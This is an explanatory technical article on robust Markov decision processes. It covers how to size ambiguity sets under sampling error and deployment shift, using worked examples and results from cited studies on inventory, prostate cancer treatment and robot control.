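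This supports the theory, but the experiment has just 20 trajectories, so the frequency of disappointment can be measured only in increments of 5 percentage points. In 500 steps, the behaviour policy takes its rarest direction less than once on average. The paper's description of the experiment also counts estimates *below* the true reward as disappointments, which is the reverse of its definition and probably a mistake.

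The other experiment compared policies by their true average reward. A machine wears out through eight states, and the planner can repair it or do nothing. The behaviour policy picked one of these actions at random. One baseline planned on the estimated kernel with no robustness, and the other used an (s,a)-rectangular KL set. For each trajectory length, Li and colleagues simulated 100 trajectories and counted how often each method produced the best policy. Their method did so most often for trajectories of up to about 400 steps, and the non-robust baseline did so most often for longer ones. With very little data, the rectangular KL set did about as well as their method. The counts do not show how large the differences in reward were.

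### How fast the risk must vanish

The user chooses the decay rate in these theorems, and a fixed rate is much stricter than it may seem. With r = 0.05 and 1,000 observations, exp(−rT) is about 2 × 10⁻²², far below any risk a planner would normally care about. The radius also stays at 0.05 regardless of how much data the planner collects, so the estimate for the risky action remains at 4.59 even when there is enough data to determine its true value of 6 accurately.

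*Learning and Decision-Making with Data* (Bennouna and Van Parys, 2021) shows that a better estimator cannot avoid this if disappointment has to vanish exponentially. For independent data with finitely many outcomes, even the best estimator stays too pessimistic however large T gets, although it may depend directly on T. The best set also changes with how fast disappointment has to vanish.

The table applies their results to the running example, assuming that the observed frequencies stay at (0.3, 0.2, 0.5).

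| Disappointment allowed after T observations | Least conservative set | Estimate at T = 1,000 | Estimate at T = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1/T | Chi-square ball of radius 2 log(T)/T | 5.49 | 5.98 |
| About exp(−0.05T) | Burg entropy ball of radius 0.05 | 4.59 | 4.59 |
| About exp(−T²) | All distributions | 0 | 0 |

The requirement in the top row tightens more slowly than exponentially. For any such requirement exp(−a), where a grows with T but more slowly than T, the best estimate is the observed mean minus √(2a × variance/T). This is the worst case over a chi-square ball whose radius shrinks to zero, so the estimate converges to the true value. In the bottom row, the requirement is so strict that the best estimator ignores the data and assumes the worst outcome.

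The choice between chi-square and the Burg entropy therefore depends on the planner's attitude to risk as well as on the data. When the balls are small, the two sets nearly coincide, so the choice often matters little. But the comparison by Bennouna and Van Parys covers only cases where every outcome has appeared at least once. For the machine with no observed breakdowns, the chi-square ball leaves the estimate at 100, as the ordinary KL ball does.

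A planner may instead want the same risk, such as 1%, at every sample size. Bennouna and Van Parys credit Lam (2019) and Duchi and colleagues (2021) with showing that a chi-square ball with a radius proportional to 1/T has the right disappointment in the limit. The machine-repair experiment is closer to this case than to the optimality theorem that motivated it, which holds ρ fixed as T grows. In the experiment, Li and colleagues set ρ = 4.5/T, which keeps exp(−ρT) at about 1%. They do prove that the estimate converges to the true average reward whenever ρ shrinks to zero.

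### What the optimality leaves out

A decay rate describes the limit of large T and leaves out factors that matter a lot for ordinary amounts of data. For independent data, Van Parys and colleagues also bound disappointment at any finite T by (T + 1)^S exp(−rT), where S is the number of possible next states. With 1,000 observations and three next states, setting this bound to 10% requires r = 0.023, which gives an estimate of about 5.05 for the risky action. The ordinary L1 confidence ball gave 5.5 for the same data and risk.

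This does not contradict the theorem. If both balls must achieve the decay rate 0.023, the L1 ball needs a radius of 0.21 by Hoeffding's inequality, which lowers the L1 estimate to 4.93. The Burg entropy ball is less conservative at equal decay rates, but at a finite sample size the exponential decay in its bound must offset the factor (T + 1)³, which is about a billion here.

The gap is far wider for a trajectory. The corresponding bound by Li and colleagues contains the factor (T + 1)^((SA)²). The grid has 25 states and 4 actions, so the exponent is 10,000. Even at the largest radius in the experiment, 0.01, the bound on disappointment stays at or above 1 until the trajectory has more than 16 million steps. The bound therefore does not guarantee the good results at 500 to 2,000 steps, which were observed in simulation.

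A high safe estimate also does not guarantee a high return. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data* (2021) treats the true expected cost of a decision and its disappointment as two competing measures of quality. For a planner who cares only about the true result, robustness may not help once data are plentiful. Bennouna and Van Parys cite a proof by Lam (2021) that, for single decisions and under mild conditions, planning on the observed frequencies comes closest to the best decision in large samples. The machine-repair experiment fits this pattern, since the non-robust method did better after about 400 steps. The argument for the entropy ball is strongest for planners who need an estimate they can rely on before they act, such as a hospital deciding whether to replace its current treatment policy.

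The shared budget also makes the set non-rectangular, so even evaluating one policy is computationally hard in general. The worst kernel is difficult to find because the long-run visit frequencies depend on it in a complicated way, and an ordinary descent method can get stuck at a kernel that is only locally the worst. Li and colleagues add random noise to each step to escape such kernels. Their method reaches the true minimum in the limit, but the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. They suspect that their policies did not do better on the shortest trajectories, where the set is largest, because this problem was solved imperfectly.

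A planner could instead use the smallest rectangular set that contains the ball. Every row could then use the entire budget at once, so the values of the two actions in the example would both fall, to 5.3 and 4.0. The estimate would still be safe, but no longer the least conservative.

Finally, like the other methods based on sampling error, this one needs data from the kernel under which the new policy will operate. The rate function measures how unlikely it is that chance alone would make the data differ this much from the true probabilities. In the earlier example of deployment shift, a Burg entropy ball around the old probabilities contains the new ones once its radius reaches about 0.102. A planner could choose that radius, but the theorem gives no reason to, because exp(−0.102T) is roughly the probability of a sampling error that large, not the probability that customers change their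 habits.

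## Sizing the set when the deployed environment differs from the data

Suppose two planners have identical records from the old environment in the running example, where the risky action has probabilities (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). One planner will stay in that environment, and the other will move to the new one, where the probabilities are (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The records come only from the old environment, so they are equally likely in both cases, and any formula that computes a radius from them gives both planners the same radius. No single radius suits both, because the planner who stays should use a radius near zero, while the one who moves needs an L1 radius of 0.4.

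More records from the old environment do not help to size the set, even for a Bayesian planner. If the prior treats the size of the change as independent of the old environment's probabilities, the posterior for the size of the change is the same as the prior, even after a million observations.

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) relate the radius of the ambiguity set to N, the number of observed transitions. If the policy will operate in the environment that produced the data, the radius can shrink as N grows. But if the seasons change, a supplier fails or the policy moves from a simulator to the real world, the radius has to represent a structural error in the model. It is then "not identified by N alone", so the planner needs some other source of knowledge to choose it.

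### One change in demand, three KL radii

Planners often know something about how the environment will change, but not in the units of the radius. Li and colleagues give the example of a stock-control simulator where demand follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for the number of independent arrivals in a day. The planner knows how far the true demand rate could be from the simulated one, but that distance alone does not determine the radius of a KL ball. The KL divergence of a Poisson distribution with rate λ′ from one with rate λ is λ′ log(λ′/λ) + λ − λ′. The table applies this formula to three products whose average daily demand rises by 1.

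| Old rate | New rate | KL divergence | Wasserstein distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.64 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.005 | 1 |

No single KL radius can represent "at most one more unit a day" for a warehouse that stocks all three products. A radius of 1.64 covers the change for the slowest-selling product, but it would also let the fastest-selling product's rate rise from 100 to about 119. With a radius of 0.005, the slowest-selling product's rate could rise only from 0.1 to about 0.13.

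A planner who knows the old rates can calculate a separate radius for each product, but the ball still contains much more than the planner considers possible. For the product with an old rate of 1, the chance of demand for six or more units in a day is about 0.06% at the old rate and about 1.7% at the new rate of 2. The KL ball of radius 0.39 also contains non-Poisson distributions, which let the adversary raise that chance to about 9.4%.

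The Wasserstein distance, measured in units of demand, is 1 in every row because raising the rate by 1 is the same as adding an independent source of demand that averages one unit a day. With this distance, the planner can translate what they know into a single radius.

### Ranges of physical parameters

*Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information* (Awad, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property for robots and other physical systems. It writes the next state as f(s, a, θ) plus random noise, where θ contains parameters such as masses, friction and motor strength. If changing θ by some amount moves f by at most L times that amount, and calibration or a manufacturer's tolerances limit the change in θ to ε, then the old and new next-state distributions are at most Lε apart in Wasserstein distance for every state and action. For example, if a cart moves up to 2 metres per step and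 its motor strength could be off by 5%, the radius is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 metres.

To set the radius from physical tolerances, the planner has to know which parameters can change, how they enter the dynamics, and that the noise keeps the same distribution. Any other change, such as a jammed wheel, may exceed the radius. The planner also has to choose the ground metric, for example how many metres of position should count as much as one metre per second of speed, because the tolerances do not determine it.

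The resulting ball again includes behaviour that the known limits on the motor rule out. A Wasserstein radius of 0.1 metres lets the adversary move the cart a metre off course with probability 0.1, which no motor within 5% of its nominal strength would do. Awad and colleagues also convert the radius to total variation by dividing it by the smallest distance between two states. The cart's radius becomes 0.2 if the closest states are half a metre apart, and 10 if they are a centimetre apart. A radius of 10 excludes nothing, because total variation never exceeds 1.

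A planner could use a parametric set instead of the ball, letting the adversary choose θ itself from its range, but such a set is generally not rectangular. Many engineers instead use domain randomization, which trains a policy in simulators whose parameters they draw at random from broad distributions. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) notes that this helps policies transfer from simulators to real robots but often makes them inefficient or conservative. The engineer still has to decide how broad the distributions should be, which is much like choosing a radius.

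### Bounds from experts

Sometimes an expert can put an upper bound on the size of a change without knowing its direction. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), which does not deal with sequential problems, points out that the radius can then be set directly from that bound. Total variation is probably the easiest distance for an expert to judge, and KL divergence is much harder. If a doctor says that the move to a new hospital will change the outcome for at most one patient in ten, the total-variation radius is 0.1.

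An expert may also know where the model is unreliable. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) tested the use of such knowledge on an 8 × 8 grid representing a frozen lake with holes in the ice. The agent moved in its intended direction with probability 0.4, but the planning model overstated this probability by ρ in the cells next to holes. The robust planner planned for the worst case only in those cells, with a total-variation radius of ρ. When ρ was 0.6, so that the model ruled out slipping next to a hole, the average return was 0.118 for the robust planner, 0.080 for an ordinary planner using the same model, and 0.249 for one using the true probabilities. When ρ was 0.1, the two planners with the wrong model did about equally well (0.177 and 0.172).

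The robust planner in this test was given the location and exact size of the error, so the results indicate how much correct information helps, not how to get it. Shazman and colleagues say the radius can come from confidence intervals or domain knowledge, but they list the need to know it in advance as a limitation and call estimating it reliably an open problem. If the expert fails to mark an unreliable state, the planner plans as if the model were exact there.

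Often the only expert knowledge is a belief that the old and new environments are alike. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers an agent that can collect data only in the old environment and believes that the new one has a similar structure. This belief is a reason to centre the set on the old environment, but it does not determine the radius. Researchers may try a range of values, as *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (2025) does when it tests policies at five radii from 0.01 to 0.1. Others tune the radius against simulated perturbations, or pick one at which a statistical test could not reliably tell the models apart, but none of these methods measures how much the environment will change.

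### Records from several sites

Data from several environments can help set the radius. Suppose a hospital group has a nominal model and plenty of records from nine hospitals that played no part in building it. The group measures how far each hospital's transition probabilities are from the nominal model and uses the largest distance as the radius. If a tenth hospital is no more likely than the other nine to be the furthest from the model, the chance that its distance exceeds the radius is at most 1 in 10.

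The relevant sample size is the number of hospitals. A million more patients from the same nine hospitals would make the nine distance estimates more precise, but the limit on the risk would stay at 10%. Lowering the limit to 1% with this method would take 99 hospitals.

This calculation assumes that the same process produces the old sites and the new one, which would be false if the group had opened hospitals only in cities and was now opening one in the countryside. The planner also has to decide what counts as a separate environment. Splitting the records by month would turn nine hospitals into 108 hospital-months per year, but the planner can learn little from one hospital's months about how a new hospital would differ.

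Even data from several environments may not settle how large the set should be if the new environment differs in a way that those environments do not. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) analyses this situation outside reinforcement learning. When the training environments do not determine the worst-case error, they are compatible with a set of possible objectives, and the training data cannot show which one is right.

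### Mixture sets

Li and colleagues propose a set that uses a list of models instead of a distance from a single one. The planner supplies K complete transition kernels P₁, …, P_K, called generating kernels, and a set W of allowed weights. Each weight vector w = (w₁, …, w_K) contains non-negative numbers that add up to 1. In state s, the adversary can choose any mixture

Σₖ wₖ Pₖ(s, a, s′), with w in W

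using the same weights for every action a. It can choose new weights in each state, so the set is s-rectangular. If W contains all possible weight vectors, the result is the smallest convex s-rectangular set that contains the K kernels.

In the inventory example, goods pass through several stages of a supply chain. The state records the stock on hand and the outstanding orders at every stage, and the action sets the order quantities. A single Poisson rate determines the distribution of customer demand, so the planner can list a few plausible rates, such as those for low, normal and peak season, and simulate each one. If demand might rise by 1, the planner can add the higher rate to the list without converting the increase to a KL divergence.

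Li and colleagues argue that the list also determines how errors in different actions are coupled. Suppose a small order earns 10 in low season and 2 in peak season, while a large order earns 4 in low season and 12 in peak season. An (s,a)-rectangular set lets the adversary choose peak season for the small order and low season for the large one, so the planner can guarantee only 4. In a mixture set, both orders face the same season, so a planner who chooses between them by coin toss earns 7 on average in either season. A limit on the sum of the distances for all actions would also link the actions, but Li and colleagues object that this link depends on how the planner adds up the distances rather than on what drives demand.

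This set is s-rectangular, so the adversary chooses separately in each state. It can pick peak demand whenever stock is low and low demand whenever stock is high, even though a real season lasts for months.

If W contains all weights, the planner chooses regimes instead of a radius. Li and colleagues consider it an advantage that the ambiguity set is then small when the regimes' kernels are similar and large when they differ. However, the size still depends on which regimes the planner lists. If the list omits a pandemic, the set will probably exclude the demand a pandemic would cause, but if the list includes one, the policy may have to prepare for it in every state.

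Li and colleagues give the example of a drone flying through changing wind, where the range of conditions is continuous. Weather records and forecasts give a nominal distribution over wind conditions, and each condition defines a generating kernel. The adversary may replace the nominal distribution with any other within a φ-divergence of τ. The planner draws K wind conditions from the nominal distribution and lets the adversary reweight them. Under the paper's smoothness conditions, the resulting error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. This construction again requires a radius, τ, and the weather records do not determine how far the wind on a future flight could depart from them.

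### An application to prostate cancer

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a mixture set to the drug treatment of prostate cancer. The drug works on sensitive cells, which compete with resistant ones, so pausing treatment at the right times keeps enough sensitive cells alive to hold back the resistant ones. Each month, the policy uses a blood marker called PSA to decide whether to give the drug.

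An earlier research group had fitted a simulator to the records of 32 patients. The group had estimated two of its parameters, the strength of the competition and the speed of growth, from few data and assumed they were the same for everyone. This worried Xie and colleagues, so they drw 32 random pairs of multipliers for these parameters, mostly close to 1, and each pair gave one generating kernel. In each month, the adversary picks the kernel with probability ρ, the radius, and otherwise the simulator picks one of the 32 at random. With a radius of 0.25, the adversary picks the kernel in a quarter of the months on average.

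The table gives the average number of months before the cancer progressed in simulated patients. The ordinary policy was trained on the fitted parameters alone, and the robust policy was trained at ρ = 0.25. The held-out kernels are 32 further draws from the same distribution of multipliers.

| Dynamics in the test | Ordinary policy | Robust policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted parameters | 50.4 | 48.8 |
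| Training kernels, ρ = 0.25 | 39.1 | 46.6 |
| Held-out kernels, ρ = 0.25 | 39.3 | 46.9 |
| Training kernels, ρ = 1 | 17.5 | 23.3 |
| Held-out kernels, ρ = 1 | 17.4 | 19.4 |

The robust policy kept its advantage on the held-out kernels at ρ = 0.25 but lost about two thirds of it at ρ = 1. The test doesn't check whether the multipliers have the right spread in either case, because both groups of kernels come from the same distribution. A list of 32 draws also has about a 72% chance of missing a combination of parameters with a nominal probability of 1%.

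Xie and colleagues leave the user to set ρ according to "the magnitude of the shifts expected in deployment". In their tests, the choice of ρ often mattered less than using varied kernels. Policies trained at ρ = 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 all reached between 46.5 and 46.6 months when the adversary controlled a quarter of the months on the training kernels. Even when the test had no adversary and the parameters only changed randomly each month, the three robust policies beat the ordinary one by more than seven months.

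The set covers only changes that the two parameters can represent. Xie and colleagues mention that tumours may develop new ways of resisting the drug during treatment, but in their model a sensitive cell cannot become resistant, whatever the values of the multipliers. The set also excludes errors in the PSA measurements. With random errors of up to about 20%, the robust policy reached 38.7 months, better than the ordinary policy's 33.0 but worse than the 44.5 of a policy trained with such errors.

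### How the mismatch enters the loss

Ramani provides a bound on what a planner loses when the environment changes. As before, the planner puts a ball of radius ε around the observed frequencies of N disturbances, such as daily demands. These now come from an old distribution μ, while the policy operates under a new one, μ′. The loss is the policy's expected discounted cost under μ′ minus the lowest achievable cost there, and it satisfies

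loss ≤ (2ψ(ε) + β(μ′, μ)) × Δ/(1 − γ)

with at least the probability that the ball contains the old distribution μ. The function ψ translates the radius into a common unit. It equals ε for the Wasserstein distance, 2ε for total variation, √(2ε) for KL and √ε for chi-square. The mismatch β(μ′, μ) is the largest difference between the averages of any function under the two distributions, among functions whose maximum size and slope add up to at most 1. The constant Δ depends on γ, on the largest cost, and on how steeply the costs and the next state respond to changes in the state and the disturbance.

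The bound therefore has a statistical part, 2ψ(ε)Δ/(1 − γ), which vanishes if the radius shrinks as N grows, and a mismatch part, β(μ′, μ)Δ/(1 − γ), which depends on neither N nor ε. Both parts are multiplied by Δ/(1 − γ). If costs lie between 0 and 1, the slopes are at most 1 and γ = 0.9, then Δ is 200 and this multiplier is 2,000. The total discounted cost cannot exceed 10 in this case, so the bound is informative only if 2ψ(ε) + β(μ′, μ) is below 0.005.

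Whatever the mismatch, the bound is lowest when the radius is as small as sampling error permits, so it also gives no reason to enlarge the ball to cover the new environment. A larger ball that contains μ′ gives the planner a cost estimate that holds after the change, but Ramani's theorem does not show that enlarging the ball brings the policy closer to the best one.

Ramani contrasts his result with one by Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), who let a robot explore the real environment before it settles on a policy. They reduce the error below the distance between the simulator and reality under additional assumptions about the transition probabilities, and show that this is generally impossible without them.

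### Learning from a little deployment data

Suppose the planner can collect 100 observations of the risky action in the new environment. The L1 formula for sampling error gives a radius of about 0.33 around the new frequencies, at the same confidence level as before. Keeping the old centre and using the new observations to estimate how far the environment has moved would not give a smaller radius, because a safe radius would then be the observed distance plus 0.33. The old data reduce the radius only if the planner knows something about how the two environments are related.

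Awad and colleagues use such knowledge to move the centre of the set. For each state and action, they find the next-state distribution that makes the few new observations most likely, subject to a limit on its distance from the old distribution, on the change in an average such as speed, or on the ratio of new to old probabilities. The planner may instead know that the two environments share most of their parameters. The ambiguity set is then a total-variation ball around the estimate.

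In the running example, suppose that five trials in the new environment reach the bad state three times and the middling and good states once each. The raw frequencies are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If the planner knows that the new distribution is within a total-variation distance of 0.2 from the old one, the most likely distribution within this limit is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), which happens to be the true one. The estimated value of the risky action is then 4, and the planner correctly prefers the safe action.

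If the limit is too small, more data will not correct the estimate. Even with unlimited observations from the new environment, a planner who wrongly assumes that the distance is at most 0.05 gets the estimate (0.35, 0.2, 0.45), under which the risky action is worth 5.5. Awad and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to the true distribution only when that distribution satisfies the limit by some margin.

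They also give a radius that covers the remaining sampling error when the transitions belong to a known parametric family and the old and new environments differ in only d₀ of its parameters. After n new observations of each state and action, this radius is C√(d₀/n). They prove that a suitable constant C exists but do not give its value, so the planner cannot calculate the radius from this result alone.

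In experiments by Awad and colleagues on six standard tasks, including cart-pole, using the limits gave much better estimates than the new observations alone. Sets centred on these estimates also led to much better results on cart-pole than a set centred on the old environment and enlarged to cover the new one. However, Awad and colleagues computed the limits from the true old and new kernels, which a real planner would not have. They also drew the observations evenly from all states and actions, whereas a hospital or a robot's owner would not want to try every action in every state. For a state and action without new observations, the method uses the old distribution or a uniform one.

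*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) trains several models of the new environment's dynamics and treats their different predictions of the next state as samples from the ambiguity set. The size of the set therefore depends on how much the models disagree, rather than on explicit limits. The paper's guarantee against large overestimates assumes that the models' prediction errors are small. The paper calls this condition "difficult to fulfill" because data from the new environment are scarce and the models tend to overfit. If all the models make the same mistake, they will agree and the set will be too small.

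A planner can also test candidate radii against data. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) does this for single purchasing decisions. For each radius, it recomputes the decision and its worst-case cost, then counts how often that cost is at least as high as the decision's average cost in fixed batches of data. The candidates go up to a radius of 1, where the set contains every possible distribution of demand, and they do not shrink as the sample grows, because a persistent error in the model would not shrink either. The count is useful for deployment only if the batches resemble the deployed environment. It also tests only the average cost of the chosen decision, so a radius can pass even though the set does not contain the true distribution.

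## What is lost and gained as the set grows

A planner who cannot derive the radius from data or expert knowledge can try several radii and compare the results, but which radius looks best depends on which of three measures the planner uses. The guaranteed value is the robust value of the policy chosen at a given radius. The nominal return is what that policy earns if the nominal model is correct, and the shifted return is what it earns in the environment where it operates.

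### Three curves in the running example

The guaranteed value cannot rise as the radius grows, because every kernel available to the adversary at a small radius is still available at a larger one. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026) uses the same argument to show that replacing a coupled set with the larger rectangular one cannot raise the robust value. No such argument applies to the other two curves.

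The table again compares the risky action, with nominal probabilities (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), and the safe action, worth 4.5. The last two columns show what the chosen action earns after two shifts, each of L1 size 0.4.

| L1 radius | Chosen action | Guaranteed value | Nominal return | Return under (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | Return under (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | risky | 6 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
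| 0.2 | risky | 5 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.29 | risky | 4.55 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.31 | safe | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | safe | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

As the radius grows to 0.3, the guaranteed value falls by 1.5, but the policy and its actual return stay the same. At 0.3 the planner switches to the safe action, which lowers the return by 1.5 if the environment stays the same, raises it by 0.5 if the harmful shift occurs, and lowers it by 3.5 if the favourable shift occurs. Increasing the radius beyond 0.3 has no further effect.

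If the only possibilities are no shift and the harmful one, switching is better on average only when the harmful shift has a probability above 75%. A planner with a radius of 0.31 already gets the full benefit, although the guarantee does not cover the shift until the radius reaches 0.4, when the set first contains the new environment.

The nominal return is highest at a radius of zero, because the policy chosen there is the best one for the nominal model, but it may not fall steadily as the radius grows. Suppose we replace the safe action with two others. A "steady" action yields 4 or 6 with equal probability, so its nominal value is 5 and its worst case is 5 − r. A "bonus" action yields 4.5 with probability 0.9 and 12.5 with probability 0.1. Its nominal value is 5.3, and its worst case drops to 4.5 at r = 0.2 and stays there, since the adversary has by then moved all the probability to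 the lower outcome. (Each ball contains only distributions over outcomes that the action can already produce.) The planner picks the risky action up to a radius of 0.25, the steady one up to 0.5, and the bonus one after that, so the nominal return falls from 6 to 5 and then rises to 5.3.

### How losses build up over a long horizon

A radius that looks harmless for one step can dominate the plan over many steps. Take the machine that earns 1 per period until it breaks down permanently, and suppose that the nominal model says it never does. A total-variation ball of radius r lets the adversary break the machine with probability r in every period. The guaranteed value is then

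1/(1 − γ(1 − r))

so the adversary in effect multiplies the discount factor by 1 − r. The table shows how much of the nominal value 1/(1 − γ) disappears from the guarantee.

| Discount factor | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

The guarantee loses about half its value when the radius r equals 1 − γ. A radius that works well on a short task can therefore be far too large for a long one, even if each step is equally uncertain in both.

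A lower guarantee does not necessarily mean a lower return. If the machine's owner has no alternative to running it, the return is the same at every radius. Actual losses accumulate when the planner repeats an overcautious choice. If the planner chose between the risky and safe actions at every step, and their values were immediate rewards, needless caution would reduce the return by 1.5/(1 − γ), or 150 at γ = 0.99. A single unnecessary detour at the start would reduce the return only by the reward lost on that detour.

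General bounds reflect the worst of these cases. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy on a fixed dataset against a KL set of learned models. They assume that the set contains the true model with high probability and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Compared with any other policy, theirs then loses at most

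√C/(1 − γ)² × √(4ε + sampling term)

with high probability, where ε is the radius and C measures how poorly the data cover the states that the other policy visits. At γ = 0.99 the first factor is 10,000 even when C is 1. Ignoring the sampling term, the bound reaches 100, the highest possible return, at a radius of just 0.000025. It would be wrong to conclude that larger sets are useless, since this is only an upper bound, but it offers no help in choosing among radii of practical size.

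A larger set may make the plan less accurate as well as more pessimistic. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, 2025) bounds the error of a learner that cannot represent the robust values exactly. Errors from each round of learning can add up to 1/(1 − γ) times their size in the final estimate, and acting on this estimate can multiply the error by another 2/(1 − γ). Some of the error terms grow with √(1 + δ), where δ is the chi-square radius.

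### Robustness as a penalty

The inner minimum often has the same effect as subtracting a penalty from the ordinary objective. Subtracting a penalty, known as regularisation, is a common way to stop a machine learning model from fitting its data too closely. Derman and colleagues (2021) proved such an equivalence for robust MDPs.

The simplest case has known transitions and uncertain rewards. Suppose the errors in the rewards of a state's actions form a vector of length at most α. If the policy gives the actions probabilities π, its worst-case expected reward is the nominal one minus α‖π‖, where ‖π‖ is the length of π. With two actions that both pay 6 and α = 1, always choosing the same action guarantees 5, while tossing a coin guarantees 6 − 0.71 = 5.29. Planning for the worst rewards is therefore the same as ordinary planning with a penalty that favours randomising. If the transitions are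 also uncertain, there is a second penalty, which also depends on the values of the next states.

The √(r × variance) that a small chi-square ball subtracts is a penalty of this second kind. For a small total-variation ball, the penalty is the radius r times the gap between the best and worst values. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, use the total-variation penalty directly in their experiments. They estimate the gap with a neural network and subtract r times that estimate from the training target.

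For large sets, the penalty no longer equals the true reduction in value. In the running example, the L1 penalty of 5r is exact up to r = 1. At r = 1.2 the penalty would bring the value down to 0, but the true worst case is 0.5, because the good state has no probability left to remove. Ignoring this limit produces the negative "probabilities" that Ho and colleagues object to.

If the radius acts as the weight on a penalty, a positive radius may help for the reasons penalties usually help, such as steadier training or less overfitting. A better return after a shift is then weak evidence that the kernels in the set resemble the shifted dynamics.

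### What happened when researchers varied the radius

In the game designed by Ghosh and colleagues, each of four agents chooses a safe or a risky action. If a fraction f of them choose the risky action, the team falls into a trap with probability 0.6f in training and (0.6 + s)f after a shift of size s. If the team avoids the trap, it earns more on average when f is larger. The table gives the average return over three independent training runs, each with a different random seed and 50 test episodes.

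| Training radius (total variation) | Return without a shift | Return after a shift of 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.366 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.214 |
| 0.2 | 0.338 | 0.254 |
| 0.3 | 0.336 | 0.262 |
| 0.4 | 0.334 | 0.257 |
| 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.259 |

After a shift of 0.4, a team in which everyone takes the risk is certain to fall into the trap, so the return at radius zero is very low. A radius of 0.1 gives almost four fifths of the largest gain. From a radius of 0.2 onwards, the return after the shift levels off, and the researchers warn against ranking the larger radii because the differences are small compared with the variation in the results. The plateau resembles the running example, where a larger radius made no difference once the planner had switched to the safe action.

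In this game, raising the radius from 0 to 0.2 lowered the return by only 0.028 without a shift and raised it by 0.217 with one. The larger radius would therefore raise the average return if the chance of the shift were above about 11%, whereas the threshold in the running example was 75%. The 0.028 figure is uncertain, though, because the reported spread of the return at radius zero was ±0.444. In a separate test with 200 episodes per seed, a radius of 0.3 lowered the return by 0.054 without a shift, and the robust agents began to outperform the ordinary ones at a shift of about 0.1.

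Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) had earlier varied the radius for a single agent in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*. They trained a neural network to balance the pole in the standard cart-pole task, using a total-variation radius of 0 and radii from 0.2 to 0.6. They then changed the task in one of three ways: replacing some of the agent's pushes with random ones, weakening the pushes, or changing the length of the pole. Each test used three seeds and 20 episodes. Increasing the radius from 0.2 to 0.6 raised the return by about 60–160% under random pushes, 30–80% under weaker pushes and 50–150% under changed pole lengths.

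They recommend choosing a radius where the gains level off, which they put at about 0.4 to 0.6. But 0.6 was the largest radius they tried, and in this comparison results for 0.4 typically fell between those for 0.2 and 0.6, so the experiment doesn't show where the gains stop. The size of the auxiliary network that computes the worst case mattered at least as much as the radius. Enlarging it from 64 to 256 units per layer raised the return by about 40–120%, 50–180% and 100–250% in the three tests.

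Chen and colleagues tested whether a larger disturbance calls for a larger radius. They ran their method, ROMBRL, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and added random noise to each change of state. With noise equal to 5% of the change, a small radius was enough. With 20% noise, a radius of 1 did worse, and radii of 20 or 50 restored the performance. KL radii this large allow large changes to the model, since a divergence of 10 is enough to move the predicted mean of a Gaussian with a fixed spread by about 4.5 standard deviations.

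Their other results suggest that the radius does not have to match the noise level closely. In the main tests they kept it at 10, and on all four Hopper datasets ROMBRL scored at least as well with 10% noise as with 5%. Averaged over nine robot tasks, it scored 92.8 without noise and 93.4 with 5% noise. MOBILE, a leading method that does not plan for a worst case, scored 95.9 and 85.3. This looks like the usual trade-off, with lower return under nominal conditions and higher return under shifted ones, but the two methods differ in much more than the radius. The paper also lists three seeds with the results tables but five in the setup description.

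The shifted return can also fall when the set becomes too large. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) adds robustness to a policy after training. Before each action, the planner simulates the future with a learned model and nudges each predicted state in the direction that lowers its estimated value. A parameter r limits the size of the nudge. When the mass of Hopper's torso was changed, performance was stable for r between 0.045 and 0.075 and got worse at 0.12. One likely reason is that large nudges lead to states for which the learned model has little data and predicts poorly.

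### Shifts inside and outside the set

The shifted return can rise as the set grows even if the set does not include the shift. Mandal and colleagues chose the chi-square divergence for shifts that change how often known outcomes occur, such as when known faults in an actuator, the part that turns a command into movement, become more frequent. If the actuator fails with probability 0.05 in the nominal model, a chi-square ball includes a failure rate of 0.15 once its radius reaches 0.21. A kind of failure with probability zero in the nominal model stays outside the ball at every radius, like the unseen disaster in the earlier example.

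The cart-pole tests include shifts on both sides of this line. The task's transitions are deterministic, so each action leads to exactly one next state. If random pushes replace a fraction ρ of the agent's pushes, half of them match the push the agent chose. The wrong push therefore occurs with probability ρ/2, which is also the total-variation distance between the old and new transitions. An unrestricted ball of radius 0.6 contains this shift even if every push is random. A weaker push or a longer pole changes the next state slightly every time. However small the change, the total-variation distance is 1, so no ball with a smaller radius contains the new transitions. Yet the larger radii improved the return in all three tests.

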